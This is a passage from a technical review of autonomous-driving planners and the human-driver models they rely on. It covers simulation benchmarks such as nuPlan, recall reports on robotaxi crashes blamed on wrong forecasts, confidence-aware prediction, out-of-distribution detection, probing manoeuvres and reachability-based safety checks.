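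A planner can exploit IDM drivers by moving in front of them, but not by crossing their path. They react only to what is ahead of them in their own lane, so they may not yield at junctions. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, show an IDM vehicle that comes from the right and always takes priority, as if the planner's car weren't there. In their tests, the rate of collisions with the planner's car was 2.33% for IDM drivers and 1.45% for drivers controlled by a neural network.

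### What changes when the simulated drivers are more realistic

Two studies retested the same planners with learned drivers in place of IDM. Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART, and Peng and colleagues used a diffusion model. Both report nuPlan's closed-loop score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, safety margins and comfort. A collision that is the planner's fault reduces the score for that scenario to zero.

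Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 planners and baselines, and nearly all the scores fell. On a general set of 1,090 scenarios, planners that imitate recorded drivers lost 5.2 points on average and rule-based planners lost 2.0. On a harder set, the imitation planners lost 2.8 and the rule-based planners lost 4.5. On the general set, the learned planners lost the most points on collisions, time to collision, progress and comfort, which depend on what other drivers do. Their scores for staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit hardly changed.

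We would expect this if the planners had been relying on accommodating traffic, but also if SMART traffic is simply harder to drive in. Hagedorn and colleagues included a control, a car that repeats what the human driver did in the recording and so can't exploit anybody. Its score still fell from 80 to 76 on the general set and from 69 to 64 on the harder one, much like the planners' scores.

The two studies also disagree. For the harder set, the table lists the IDM score first and the score among learned drivers second. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner. *CaRL* (2025) describes how it combines target speeds with sideways offsets, simulates each combination and scores it much as the benchmark does. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner imitate recorded driving.

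| Planner | Hagedorn and colleagues (SMART) | Peng and colleagues (diffusion model) |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 76 → 74 | 75 → 67 |
| PlanTF | 59 → 58 | 60 → 73 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| Recorded human driving | 69 → 64 | 69 → 86 |

The IDM scores agree almost exactly, so the difference must come from the new traffic. PDM-Closed stays well ahead of the two imitators among SMART drivers but falls behind both among the diffusion drivers. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners may have exploited IDM's simple behaviour. That may be true, but the recorded human gained 17 points in their traffic, which suggests that this traffic suits any car that drives like the recording. In their simulation, only the vehicles that interact most with the planner's car react to it, while the rest replay what they did around the human.

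Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, offer another explanation. Some scoring rules reward a planner for staying close to the recorded human's path, which becomes harder when other vehicles react. They tested their planner on 150 scenarios from Waymo's data. It did about as well as the human on average (a difference of 0.04 percentage points) on 16 safety and traffic rules that don't depend on the recording, but 10.1 points worse on the two rules that do. They suggest that this partly explains the score changes in both nuPlan studies, but they did not rerun either one. This explanation doesn't account for the increase in collisions among SMART drivers, because collisions are counted without reference to the recorded human's path.

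### A planner trained against IDM drivers

The best test of exploitation would be to train a planner among IDM drivers and then run it among different ones. CaRL, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning among IDM drivers in nuPlan, comes close to providing this test. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly trained a policy inside an imitation of Doom, and the policy learned tricks that failed in the real game.

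When the traffic changed from IDM to SMART drivers, CaRL's score fell only from 93 to 90 on the general set and from 85 to 82 on the harder one, and it ranked first on both with SMART drivers. So what it had learned from IDM mostly carried over.

The results were different in dense traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues also ran 30 lane-change scenarios from interPlan, a benchmark that adds vehicles to real scenes, with ten scenarios at each of three traffic densities.

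| Planner | Low density, IDM → SMART | Medium density, IDM → SMART | High density, IDM → SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
| DTPP | 65 → 58 | 66 → 56 | 73 → 24 |
| PlanTF | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |

CaRL lost more than half its score at high density, where a lane change depends most on another driver making room. Hagedorn and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to the traffic it trained in. But two planners that learned from recorded human driving also lost points. PlanTF lost 32, and DTPP, which combines learned forecasts with a search over possible plans, lost 49. A planner can therefore lose this much without having trained against IDM. Hagedorn and colleagues also say that lane changes in the densest SMART traffic are often infeasible, so a planner could score badly there without having learned any bad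 behavior. The scores are also noisy because each density has only ten scenarios.

Hagedorn and colleagues propose training CaRL among SMART drivers as a next step. Testing that version and the original in both kinds of traffic would distinguish between these explanations.

SMART drivers are more realistic than IDM drivers by most measures. Over eight seconds, their average distance from where the real vehicles went was 0.75 metres, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM drivers. They may still yield too readily, because SMART learned from recorded traffic. To make the simulation repeatable, Hagedorn and colleagues also set SMART to always select its most probable next movement, so a simulated driver with a 60% chance of yielding will always yield. If a planner also forecasts with SMART, the simulated drivers would behave just as it predicts, which would hide many of its forecasting errors.

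### Do wrong forecasts cause bad plans?

Scores don't reveal why a planner chose a manoeuvre. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* instead examined the inside of three networks: one that imitates recorded drivers, one that learned by reinforcement learning, and SMART. It used linear probing, which fits a simple classifier to the numbers inside a network to find out what information they contain. One probe used the network's internal representation of a nearby vehicle to predict which square of a 64-square grid that vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later, with each square 12.5 metres wide. A second probe did the same for the network's own car, which gave a rough reading of its plan.

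The researchers then altered the forecast and checked whether the plan changed. The probe has a set of weights w_l for each square l, and adding these weights to a vehicle's representation g pushes the forecast towards that square:

g′ = g + (α/|S|) Σ_s w_l^s

Here s runs over the forecast times in the set S, and α controls the strength of the change. They altered g in an early layer of the network and read the plan from a later one. In some scenes they disturbed the forecast, for example by placing another vehicle in the car's path, and in others they corrected a wrong forecast.

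| Network | Plan changed after a disturbed forecast | Plan changed after a corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

Overall, the plan changed in 113 of 181 cases (62%), so forecasts inside these networks often help to cause the plan. The cases most relevant to exploitation are those in which the new forecast made it reasonable to speed up, for example because the vehicle in front would pull away, since an overly optimistic forecast has the same effect. The reinforcement-learning network planned to go faster in 11 of 16 of these speed-up cases and SMART in 13 of 18, but the imitation network in only 4 of 15.

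This evidence is limited because the researchers read the changed plans through a probe and never drove them. The probe's squares are 12.5 metres wide, so it can miss important differences within a square. Replacing a forecast with a random one also sometimes scrambled the plan, so some of the changes may come from disturbing the network in general. None of these networks searches through candidate manoeuvres and scores them with a separate human model. The experiment therefore shows that a wrong forecast can produce a bad plan, but not that a search would select the plans with the most favourable errors.

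Two other results suggest that a network can drive well on average while forecasting poorly. In simulated crashes, the imitation network's information about the vehicle it was about to hit became prominent only in the last second before impact, too late to avoid it. The reinforcement-learning network showed a similar pattern, although it crashed much less often. The studies of both networks used simulated traffic. In another test, the networks drove worse when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, which should have made driving easier. The networks had apparently learned to use other vehicles as cues for something besides avoiding them.

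### Checking the driver model before a planner relies on it

If bad forecasts cause bad plans, researchers should check a driver model before building a planner around it. Siebinga and colleagues, who tested the driver model from the 2016 planner, argue for this. They point out that researchers had demonstrated influence-aware planners in two ways, and that neither shows much about real traffic. Some had used simulated drivers, often based on models that nobody had compared with natural driving. Siebinga and colleagues knew of no such validation of IDM for this purpose, although some studies used it to predict other drivers and others used it to simulate them. Other researchers had tested real people in simple simulators with a top-down view, where a crash is harmless and nobody feels the car move.

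Testing an unproven planner on a real road could be dangerous, so the recommended starting point is recordings of natural traffic. These should preferably come from drones or fixed cameras, because people may drive differently when they know they are being recorded. The developer should use every example of a type of manoeuvre, such as all lane changes, rather than pick out convenient ones. The developer then checks whether the modelled driver changes lane, stays behind or crashes in the situations where a human changed lane. Only after this check should the developer compare how the model and the human carry out the same manoeuvre, including the gaps they leave and how long they take.

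This order prevents a small average error from hiding a serious one. A modelled driver who drifts into a car in the next lane may be only a metre or two from the real driver's position, so the forecast scores well on distance even though it predicts a crash that didn't happen.

Siebinga and colleagues accept that an imperfect model may be good enough for a particular planner, and they suggest testing how large the errors can get before the planner stops driving safely. But comparing a model with recordings won't expose every error that matters to a planner. The misleading 97% forecast in the earlier junction example would match the recordings perfectly. Validation on natural driving can therefore rule out a bad model, but a model that passes may still be unsafe for a planner that pushes in.

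### Crashes that companies blame on a wrong forecast

Tests with simulated drivers can't show how often this happens on the road. In the United States, a manufacturer that recalls a vehicle or its driving software has to file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Manufacturers write these reports themselves, and in several they attribute a crash to their software wrongly predicting what another vehicle would do.

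On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi owned by Amazon's Zoox was driving in Las Vegas when a car came out of a driveway. *Amazon's Zoox Recalls Robotaxis After Software-Linked Crash* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the robotaxi predicted the car would keep moving forward, and responded by slowing down and steering. The car stopped in the shoulder lane instead, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit it (Carrier Management, 2025). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would proceed into the robotaxi's lane. Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, and had updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April.

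Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, reported a more complicated case. On 3 June 2022, one of its cars was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph, in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the Cruise car predicted that the other driver would turn right into its path, so it braked hard mid-turn. The other driver went straight and hit the back of the Cruise car.

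Cruise disabled such turns across its fleet, reduced the area in which it operated, and updated the software on 80 vehicles a month later. The police considered the other driver most at fault. Cruise seems to have been reluctant to call this a defect. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), NHTSA suggested a recall notice as the proper way to inform the public, and Cruise agreed in deference to the agency.

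In both crashes, the wrong forecast seems to have determined what the car did. With a correct forecast of the other driver's actions, the car would presumably have acted differently, so both crashes pass the substitution test from the first section. According to the Cruise report, the software had to choose between two risks and picked the one with "the least potential for a serious collision". Stopping looked safer than continuing only because of the forecast.

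That makes exploitation possible, but neither report establishes it. As with the bus collision, the test means little unless we know that the planner compared alternatives, because almost any crash that results from a wrong forecast will pass it, even if the software considered only one plan. Each of these two cars was also trying to avoid a vehicle that it predicted would enter its path, rather than pushing into a gap and relying on another driver to yield.

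Two other crashes look even more like ordinary misprediction. On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus whose rear half had blocked the car's sensors from seeing the front half. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software assumed that the front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. Cruise changed the software on 300 vehicles within two days. The forecast didn't depend on the car's own plan, and the car just kept following the bus, which even a planner with no alternatives to compare might have done.

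In the other case, a Waymo car in Phoenix touched a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car touched the same pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says that the software may have mispredicted how the towed vehicle would move, and that Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles. The error concerned the geometry of towing more than human behaviour, but the second collision suggests that cars with the same software are likely to misjudge the same situation in the same way.

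The case that looks most like exploitation from the outside came in August 2026, when Avride, another developer of automated cars, recalled software for up to 223 vehicles. The software may change lanes, merge or veer "without yielding or maintaining a safe distance from other vehicles" (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes this to situations in which the system may make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence", and warns that the human operator on board may not have time to intervene. The remedy is a software update. NHTSA has also opened an investigation that cites a series of crash reports.

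A car might merge without leaving enough room because its planner predicts that other drivers will brake, because it failed to detect them, or because its reward gives too little weight to distance. The recall describes the confidence of the manoeuvre but doesn't identify any prediction of what the other drivers would do, so we can't tell which of these happened.

Most of the other recalls from 2026 did not involve forecasting people's behavior. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo software that could keep driving into flooded lanes, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo software that could enter freeway construction zones. Zoox's July recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), concerned heavy smoke. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police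 hand signals, as Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A December 2025 recall is more relevant. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again too early because its software determined that the car was in the bus's way. This error involved misjudging what another driver needed, rather than forecasting what that driver would do.

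### What the recall reports leave out

The reports describe what the car predicted and did. Like the accounts of the 2016 bus collision, they omit the rejected plans and their scores, so we can't tell whether the search chose a manoeuvre because of an error or whether the error would have misled any planner.

Zoox and Cruise could probably find out whether their planners exploited prediction errors. Zoox used simulation to work out when its fault occurs, and Cruise determined that its updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the 2022 crash. But the update improved Cruise's predictions in several ways at once, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of the forecast that went wrong. Running the substitution test on the old planner would be a cleaner check.

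It is also hard to tell from the reports how common the problem is. Cruise counted one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. With only one event, the true rate could be as high as about one in 22,000. The count also doesn't cover merges or lane changes, where a planner has more to gain from expecting others to yield.

Crash counts are an incomplete measure because other drivers prevent many crashes. If a robotaxi cuts in because of a bad forecast and the driver behind brakes hard enough to avoid it, there is no collision to report. The car's log will record that it cut in and the other driver yielded. Training the next human response model on that log will teach it to predict that such drivers yield.

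## Can a planner detect that its human model is failing?

The recall reports describe wrong forecasts that engineers identified after a crash, but a car can sometimes notice a wrong forecast much sooner. If its model predicts that the driver behind will brake and the driver keeps the same speed, the car's sensors detect this within a fraction of a second. A planner can compare each forecast with what the person then does and keep a running estimate, called model confidence, of how well the model explains that person. When model confidence drops, the planner can rely on the model less.

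### Estimating confidence on the move

Much of the work on this builds on a method from Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. It uses the noisy-rational or Boltzmann model, which the two-level overtaking planner also used. The better an action u is for a person in situation x, the more probable it is:

P(u | x; β) ∝ exp(β Q(x, u))

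Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model explains a person's behavior, whereas cognitive scientists usually treat it as a measure of how rational the person is. Someone who swerves around a puddle that the robot doesn't know about is acting rationally, but the model explains their path badly, so β should be low.

The robot keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten possible values. After each action it updates them with Bayes' rule:

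new b(β) = P(u | x; β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′) b(β′)

Suppose a driver can either yield or not, and the model values yielding 1 point higher. The planner considers only β = 5, with a weight of 0.9, and β = 0, with a weight of 0.1. The chance that the driver fails to yield is 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7%, at β = 5, and 50% at β = 0. The planner's forecast is the weighted average:

0.9 × 0.0067 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5.6%

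Now the driver fails to yield. That was 75 times more likely under β = 0, so the weight on β = 0 rises from 10% to 0.05/0.056, or about 89%, and the predicted chance of another failure rises to about 45%. In the earlier junction example, pulling out is worthwhile only if at least 91% of drivers yield, so the car would have pulled out before this observation but would wait after it. After this one failure, the driver would have to yield seven times in a row to bring the weight on β = 0 back below 10%.

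The robot forecasts several steps ahead by applying the model repeatedly and averaging over the values of β. When confidence is high, a walking person's predicted positions form a narrow path towards their goal. When confidence is low, the positions spread out in all directions, and the robot has to give the person more room. Low confidence doesn't make the forecast pessimistic, though. In the example, a planner with no confidence in its model still predicts a 50% chance of a yield.

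### A drone and a coffee spill

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups, then replayed the recordings while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. Its planner rejected any point on a path where the predicted chance of a collision was above 1%. They compared a drone that estimated β with drones that fixed it at 0.05 or 10.

When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three drones did about equally well. In another set-up, people had to walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model. The drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person. In the last set-up, people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one. All three drones kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

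The drone with a fixed low β came closer to people at the spill, which is odd because a forecast that allows for almost any movement should keep the drone well away. Perhaps the forecast covered so much of the room that no route looked clearly safer than another. The team also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but the main comparison used recordings of people, who therefore couldn't react to the drone.

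### What the safety certificate assumes

The method provides a probabilistic safety certificate by combining the forecast with a guaranteed limit on how far wind and inertia can push the drone off its planned path. The planner adds this limit as a margin around every point on the path, then checks the chance that the person will be inside it.

The certificate takes its probabilities from the human model, so a limit of 1% means little if the forecast is wrong in a way that β doesn't capture. It also relies on an approximation. The planner needs the chance of a collision at any time along the path, which takes too long to calculate, so it uses the chance at the single riskiest moment. That is only a lower bound:

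P(collision at some time) ≥ max over τ of P(collision at time τ)

If a path has 20 moments with a 1% collision risk each, the total risk could be as low as 1%, if the same few possible walks cause the collision every time. It would be 18% if the moments were independent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation tends to underestimate the risk. They argue that replanning compensates for this, because the robot can abandon a plan it once judged safe. This argument is reasonable for a drone flying at 0.25 m/s, but less so for a car already halfway into a gap.

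The certificate also assumes that the person does not react to the robot. This is cautious in one respect, since the planner can't plan on people getting out of the way, but it can still choose a route through a spot that the model wrongly predicts will be empty. Because of this assumption, the experiment didn't test the failure that matters most for merging, which is a plan that relies on another driver yielding when that driver doesn't.

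### More people and more robots

In *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018), each person gets a separate forecast, and the robots plan in a fixed order of priority. The chance of hitting anybody is then roughly

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

where p_i is the chance of hitting person i. The forecasts ignore how people affect each other. Bajcsy and colleagues expected the confidence estimate to make up for this, because people who step around each other will look less predictable. In a test with two quadcopters and two people, the forecasts did widen as the people passed each other, and one drone waited until they had. In a simulation, five robots crossed part of a university campus among ten pedestrians, and all of them reached their goals.

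The early versions were slow. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaced the full calculation with 8,192 random samples processed in parallel on a graphics processor. This produced about 125 forecasts a second for one person, about 300 times as many as a basic version on an ordinary processor. The paper's wheeled robot moved among up to five people in a room of about 10 by 5 metres.

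### Drivers who respond to the car

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) adds a confidence parameter, β, to a model in which the driver either follows the car's lead or expects the car to adapt. The same formula gives the probability of each trajectory, but a trajectory's value to the driver also depends on what the car does. The software estimates the driver's role and β together.

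The planner always assumed that the driver would follow, as the 2016 planner did. A separate safety monitor used the confidence estimate and took control from the planner when a crash was about to become unavoidable. The monitor ignored anything the driver was very unlikely to do, which ruled out many actions when β was high. When β was close to 0, all of the driver's options were about equally likely under the model, whatever the car did, so the monitor guarded against every one of them and didn't rely on the car's influence over the driver.

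Tian and colleagues compared this monitor with a worst-case monitor, which always guards against everything a driver could physically do. The table shows how often each took control, with the worst-case monitor first.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modelled | 23.3 → 4.7 | 28.3 → 9.2 |
| Behaves roughly as modelled | 29.8 → 7.3 | 43.2 → 17.4 |
| Distracted, ignores the car | 42.1 → 41.7 | 64.8 → 62.3 |

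Neither monitor allowed any collisions in 20 runs per test. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate but kept the driver's role, the car hit the distracted driver at the roundabout in 25% of runs. This is good evidence that a confidence estimate can protect a car whose planner expects too much cooperation. They also kept the confidence estimate but removed the role, using a model of a driver who ignores the car. There were no collisions, but the monitor took over about as often as the worst-case one, even with a cooperative driver. Confidence stayed low because a model that leaves out the car can't explain a driver's responses to it.

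*Driving is a Game* uses confidence to choose between two forecasts of each nearby vehicle. One ignores the car's plan, and the other assumes that all the vehicles adapt to each other. The planner starts with the plain forecast and changes the weight w of each possible trajectory by

new w = w · exp(c R)

where R measures how well the trajectory suits that driver, given what everyone else might do. The confidence c is the probability that the forecast with mutual adaptation explains the vehicle's recent movement better. If c is 0, the weights don't change and the planner is left with the plain forecast. This is a more useful fallback than treating every action as equally likely, because it still predicts that most people will stay in their lane. In simulations with learned drivers, adding confidence improved the score for time to collision, especially in lane changes. It had no consistent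 effect on the other scores.

### Confidence in a neural network

The same idea works for neural networks, which have no Q or β of their own. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) applied it to Trajectron++, a network that predicts a driver's steering and acceleration as a bell curve with covariance Σ. They replaced Σ with Σ/β, where β ranges from 1 (full confidence) down to 0.03. At the lowest confidence, the curve is almost six times as wide as at full confidence.

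They tested this on two scenes in which they expected Trajectron++ to do badly. In one, a driver makes a U-turn from the right-hand lane as the automated car approaches at 21 m/s. With the confidence estimate, the car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped by braking at 4.2 m/s². Without it, the car detected the danger only 10 metres before the line and crashed despite braking as hard as it could. In the other scene, a driver runs a stop sign. The car detected the danger at 48 metres with the confidence estimate and at 6 metres without it, and again it crashed only without the estimate.

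These are large differences, but Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lower limit on β by hand to work in these two scenes. The car's planner also drove straight ahead at a constant speed unless it predicted a collision, so it had no opportunity to choose a manoeuvre on the basis of an overly favourable forecast. Both crashes without the confidence estimate resulted from ordinary mispredictions.

### When the warning comes too late

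The planner's confidence in its human model falls only after the person has departed from the forecast, when the car may already be committed to its manoeuvre. In the U-turn scene, the car needed at least 22 metres to stop at full braking, so a warning at 52 metres left about 1.4 seconds before it had to start braking.

A car that relies on another driver to yield may have no such margin, because the driver can't fail to yield until the car has started to pull out. In Tang and colleagues' simulation of two cars approaching a crossing, the human driver had no reason to brake during the first 0.75 seconds of the robot's manoeuvre, so a driver who was about to yield would have looked the same as one who wasn't. Real drivers also need time to react, so the planner has to wait even longer before it can infer anything from a lack of braking.

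Some forecast errors are normal, which further delays the detection of failing forecasts. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that forecast errors in ordinary traffic switch between a low and a high level. The high level accounted for 6% to 42% of cases, depending on the dataset and the forecasting network. A detector with a single threshold would either raise constant alarms in a busy city centre or miss real failures on a motorway, so their detector adjusts its threshold to the current error level.

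Their later detector, in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026), keeps a running score W:

new W = max(0, W + D − ζ)

D measures how much a recent batch of errors differs from normal, and ζ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but later detection. This tradeoff is favorable because the guaranteed average time between false alarms grows exponentially with b, while the upper bound on the delay grows only linearly.

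The delay is still long for a merge. In one comparison, the new detector took 17.5 time steps on average and the 2025 version took 26.9. At ten steps a second, 17.5 steps is 1.75 seconds, in which a car at 21 m/s covers 37 metres. At two steps a second, the rate of the nuScenes recordings, it would be almost nine seconds. A detector that scores whole forecasts also can't fully check a three-second forecast until three seconds have passed.

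Guo and Su tested their detector on recordings in which they had shifted vehicles' paths by about half a metre on average. These shifts raised the forecasting error by 148%. When they set the detector to catch 95% of the shifted cases, it also flagged 24% of normal cases on motorways and 39% in dense city traffic. They have not yet connected the detector to a planner, so it is unclear how many crashes it would prevent or how often it would stop a car unnecessarily.

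### Predictable until the car pulls out

A confidence estimate can also be misleadingly high. Suppose the driver in the worked example is cruising along the main road, and the car hasn't tried to pull out yet. The model predicts that the driver will stay in their lane with the same probabilities as before, 99.3% at β = 5 and 50% at β = 0. After ten such observations, which might take a second, the weight on β = 0 has fallen from 10% to about 0.01%. The predicted chance that the driver will fail to yield has fallen from 5.6% to 0.7%, although the driver hasn't yet had a reason to yield. If the car then pulls out and the driver doesn't yield, the first failure raises this chance only to 1.1%, and the second raises it to 20%.

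Designers can limit this by making the planner discount older observations. The method of Fisac and colleagues lets the probabilities for β drift back towards equality between observations, and Nakamura and Bansal mix a fixed share of the starting probabilities back in at every step. If that share is 10% in the example, the probability of β = 0 settles at about 2%, and a single failure to yield raises the predicted chance of another to 27%. The planner reacts faster, but before the failure it still predicts only a 1.6% chance that the driver won't yield, which is lower than its prediction before it had observed the driver at all.

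A better remedy may be to make confidence depend on the planned action. The planner could keep one estimate of how well the model predicts people when the car waits, and another for when it pulls out. Ten observations of cruising would then leave the second estimate unchanged. Tian and colleagues' forecasts depend on the car's plan, but they use one value of β for every plan. The estimate in *Driving is a Game* comes closer, because it measures whether people adapt to each other as predicted. But its two forecasts may be almost identical until the car does something that others need to respond to, so before then their accuracy is little help in deciding which to trust. Separate estimates would also each be based on less data, with the least for the unusual manoeuvres that most need checking.

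Statistical guarantees have a similar weakness. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to draw a region around each new forecast that should contain, say, 95% of outcomes. This works only if the new situations resemble the old ones. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that using these regions changes how the planner drives, which changes how people respond and makes the regions inaccurate. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift. Both papers propose alternating between adjusting the planner and recalibrating the regions, and Binny gives conditions under which this process converges. But recalibration requires data on how people respond to the new planner, and a developer can't collect that from real traffic before the planner has driven in it.

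### Probing before committing

The car could instead test how a driver responds while it can still back out. Mustafa and colleagues note that human drivers do this when they inch forward during a merge to see whether anyone makes room. A planner can do the same if it values an action for what it would reveal as well as for its immediate result. Engineers call this approach dual control.

At the junction in the earlier example, 60% of drivers yield, and the car gains 1 point if it pulls out and gets a yield but loses 10 if it doesn't. Without further information it should wait. Suppose the car can edge forward first, and 90% of the drivers who would yield slow down in response, but so do 5% of those who wouldn't. If the car pulls out only when the driver slows, it gets a yield 96% of the time, and the average gain is

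0.6 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.34 points

per encounter, minus the cost of the probe. But if 15% of the unyielding drivers also slow down, perhaps because the car startled them, slowing predicts a yield only 90% of the time. That is just below the 91% needed, so the probe would be useless.

Planners have found such probes in simulation. In *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), a car on a slip road must infer whether an approaching driver is cautious or aggressive. It briefly accelerates after 0.8 seconds, and when the driver yields, it classifies them as cautious. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar merge in which the probing planner merges ahead of the other vehicle, while planners that don't probe merge behind it. A controller that switches between planners used the probing one for only 8.6%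 of the manoeuvre, then changed to a more cautious one near the merge.

These are single episodes with simulated drivers. The planner also has to interpret the driver's reaction using a human model that may be wrong. A driver who lifts off the accelerator when a car makes a small probing movement may still close the gap when it tries to move in. The opposite error occurs in an example from *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), where the probe at first made the driver seem more likely to be aggressive, and the car identified them as cooperative only later.

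A probe also has to be safe if the person responds badly. Google's car was moving at less than 2 mph when it hit the bus, so moving slowly wasn't enough. And if cars probe often, regular commuters may learn to ignore the probes or close the gap sooner, as people did in Sagheb's experiments.

### When doubt keeps the car waiting

Low confidence can make a robot too cautious to be useful. When Lu and colleagues tested their robot among several people, the forecasts covered most of the free floor and left the robot almost nowhere to go. They fixed this by adding the assumption that people who are standing still won't suddenly move off at speed. This makes the robot more useful, but it rules out some of the surprises that the wide forecasts were meant to cover. They also saw near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. People often adjusted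 to the robot too, which the model didn't include.

Caution can also perpetuate itself, as it did for the neural network that underrated merging in Swamy and colleagues' study. A car that always waits when its confidence is low never gets data on whether the driver would have yielded. Gentle probes are one way to get that data.

*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) combines probing with a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the planner is about the other driver's character. The car drives cautiously while it is uncertain, probes to find out more, and carries out its manoeuvre once further probing would add little. The paper proves a limit on how much worse this planner does, on average, than one that knows the driver's true character. The limit depends on how much ambiguity remains and how accurately the software solves the planning problem. But a planner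 can have very little ambiguity left and still be wrong, if the driver is of a kind its model doesn't include.

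## How can a planner guard against responses its model thinks unlikely?

To guard against drivers its model doesn't include, a planner can prepare for several responses at once, including some that the model rates as improbable. This is robust prediction: the software predicts a set of plausible responses, and the plan has to be acceptable against all of them. Write C(u) for the responses that the planner allows for if the car follows plan u, and R(u, h) for the score if the other driver responds with h. The planner chooses

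u* = argmax over u of [min over h in C(u) of R(u, h)]

If the driver's real response is in C(u*), the car scores at least as well as the planner predicted, however many plans it compared, so the optimizer's curse does no harm. But this protection depends on how C is built. If C leaves out the real response for even a few plans, those plans can look better than they are, and the search will tend to pick them.

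### Everything the other driver could do

The most cautious planner allows for every physically possible response. Reachability analysis computes which situations can follow from the present one, given limits on how hard vehicles can brake, accelerate and steer. The forward reachable set contains every position the other vehicle could occupy at a given time. Suppose a driver at 15 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s². The possible positions span 5.5 metres after one second, 22 metres after two and 44 metres after three. A planner that must avoid that whole stretch will rarely find a gap in dense traffic.

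Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* that this is more cautious than necessary, because it ignores that the car can see where the other driver goes and react. They use backward reachability instead. The calculation starts from collisions and works backwards to find every situation in which the other driver could force a collision whatever the car did. It gives each situation x (the vehicles' relative position, heading and speeds) a value V, which is roughly the distance in metres that would be left between the vehicles if the other driver did their best to hit the car and the car did its best to get away. As long as V is positive, the car has an escape manoeuvre.

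Their controller leaves the planner alone until V falls to 0.05. From then on, it allows only those steering and acceleration commands u_R for which

min over u_H of ∇V · f(x, u_R, u_H) ≥ 0

where f describes how the situation changes from moment to moment. In words, V must not fall even if the other driver does the worst possible thing. Among the allowed commands, the controller picks the one that keeps the car closest to its planned path. The reachability calculation took about 70 hours on an eight-core processor, but the car only has to look up the stored results, which it does 100 times a second.

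This safety check doesn't use the human model. The planner, from *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, can still predict that the other driver will make room, but the controller prevents the car from acting on that prediction by giving up its escape route.

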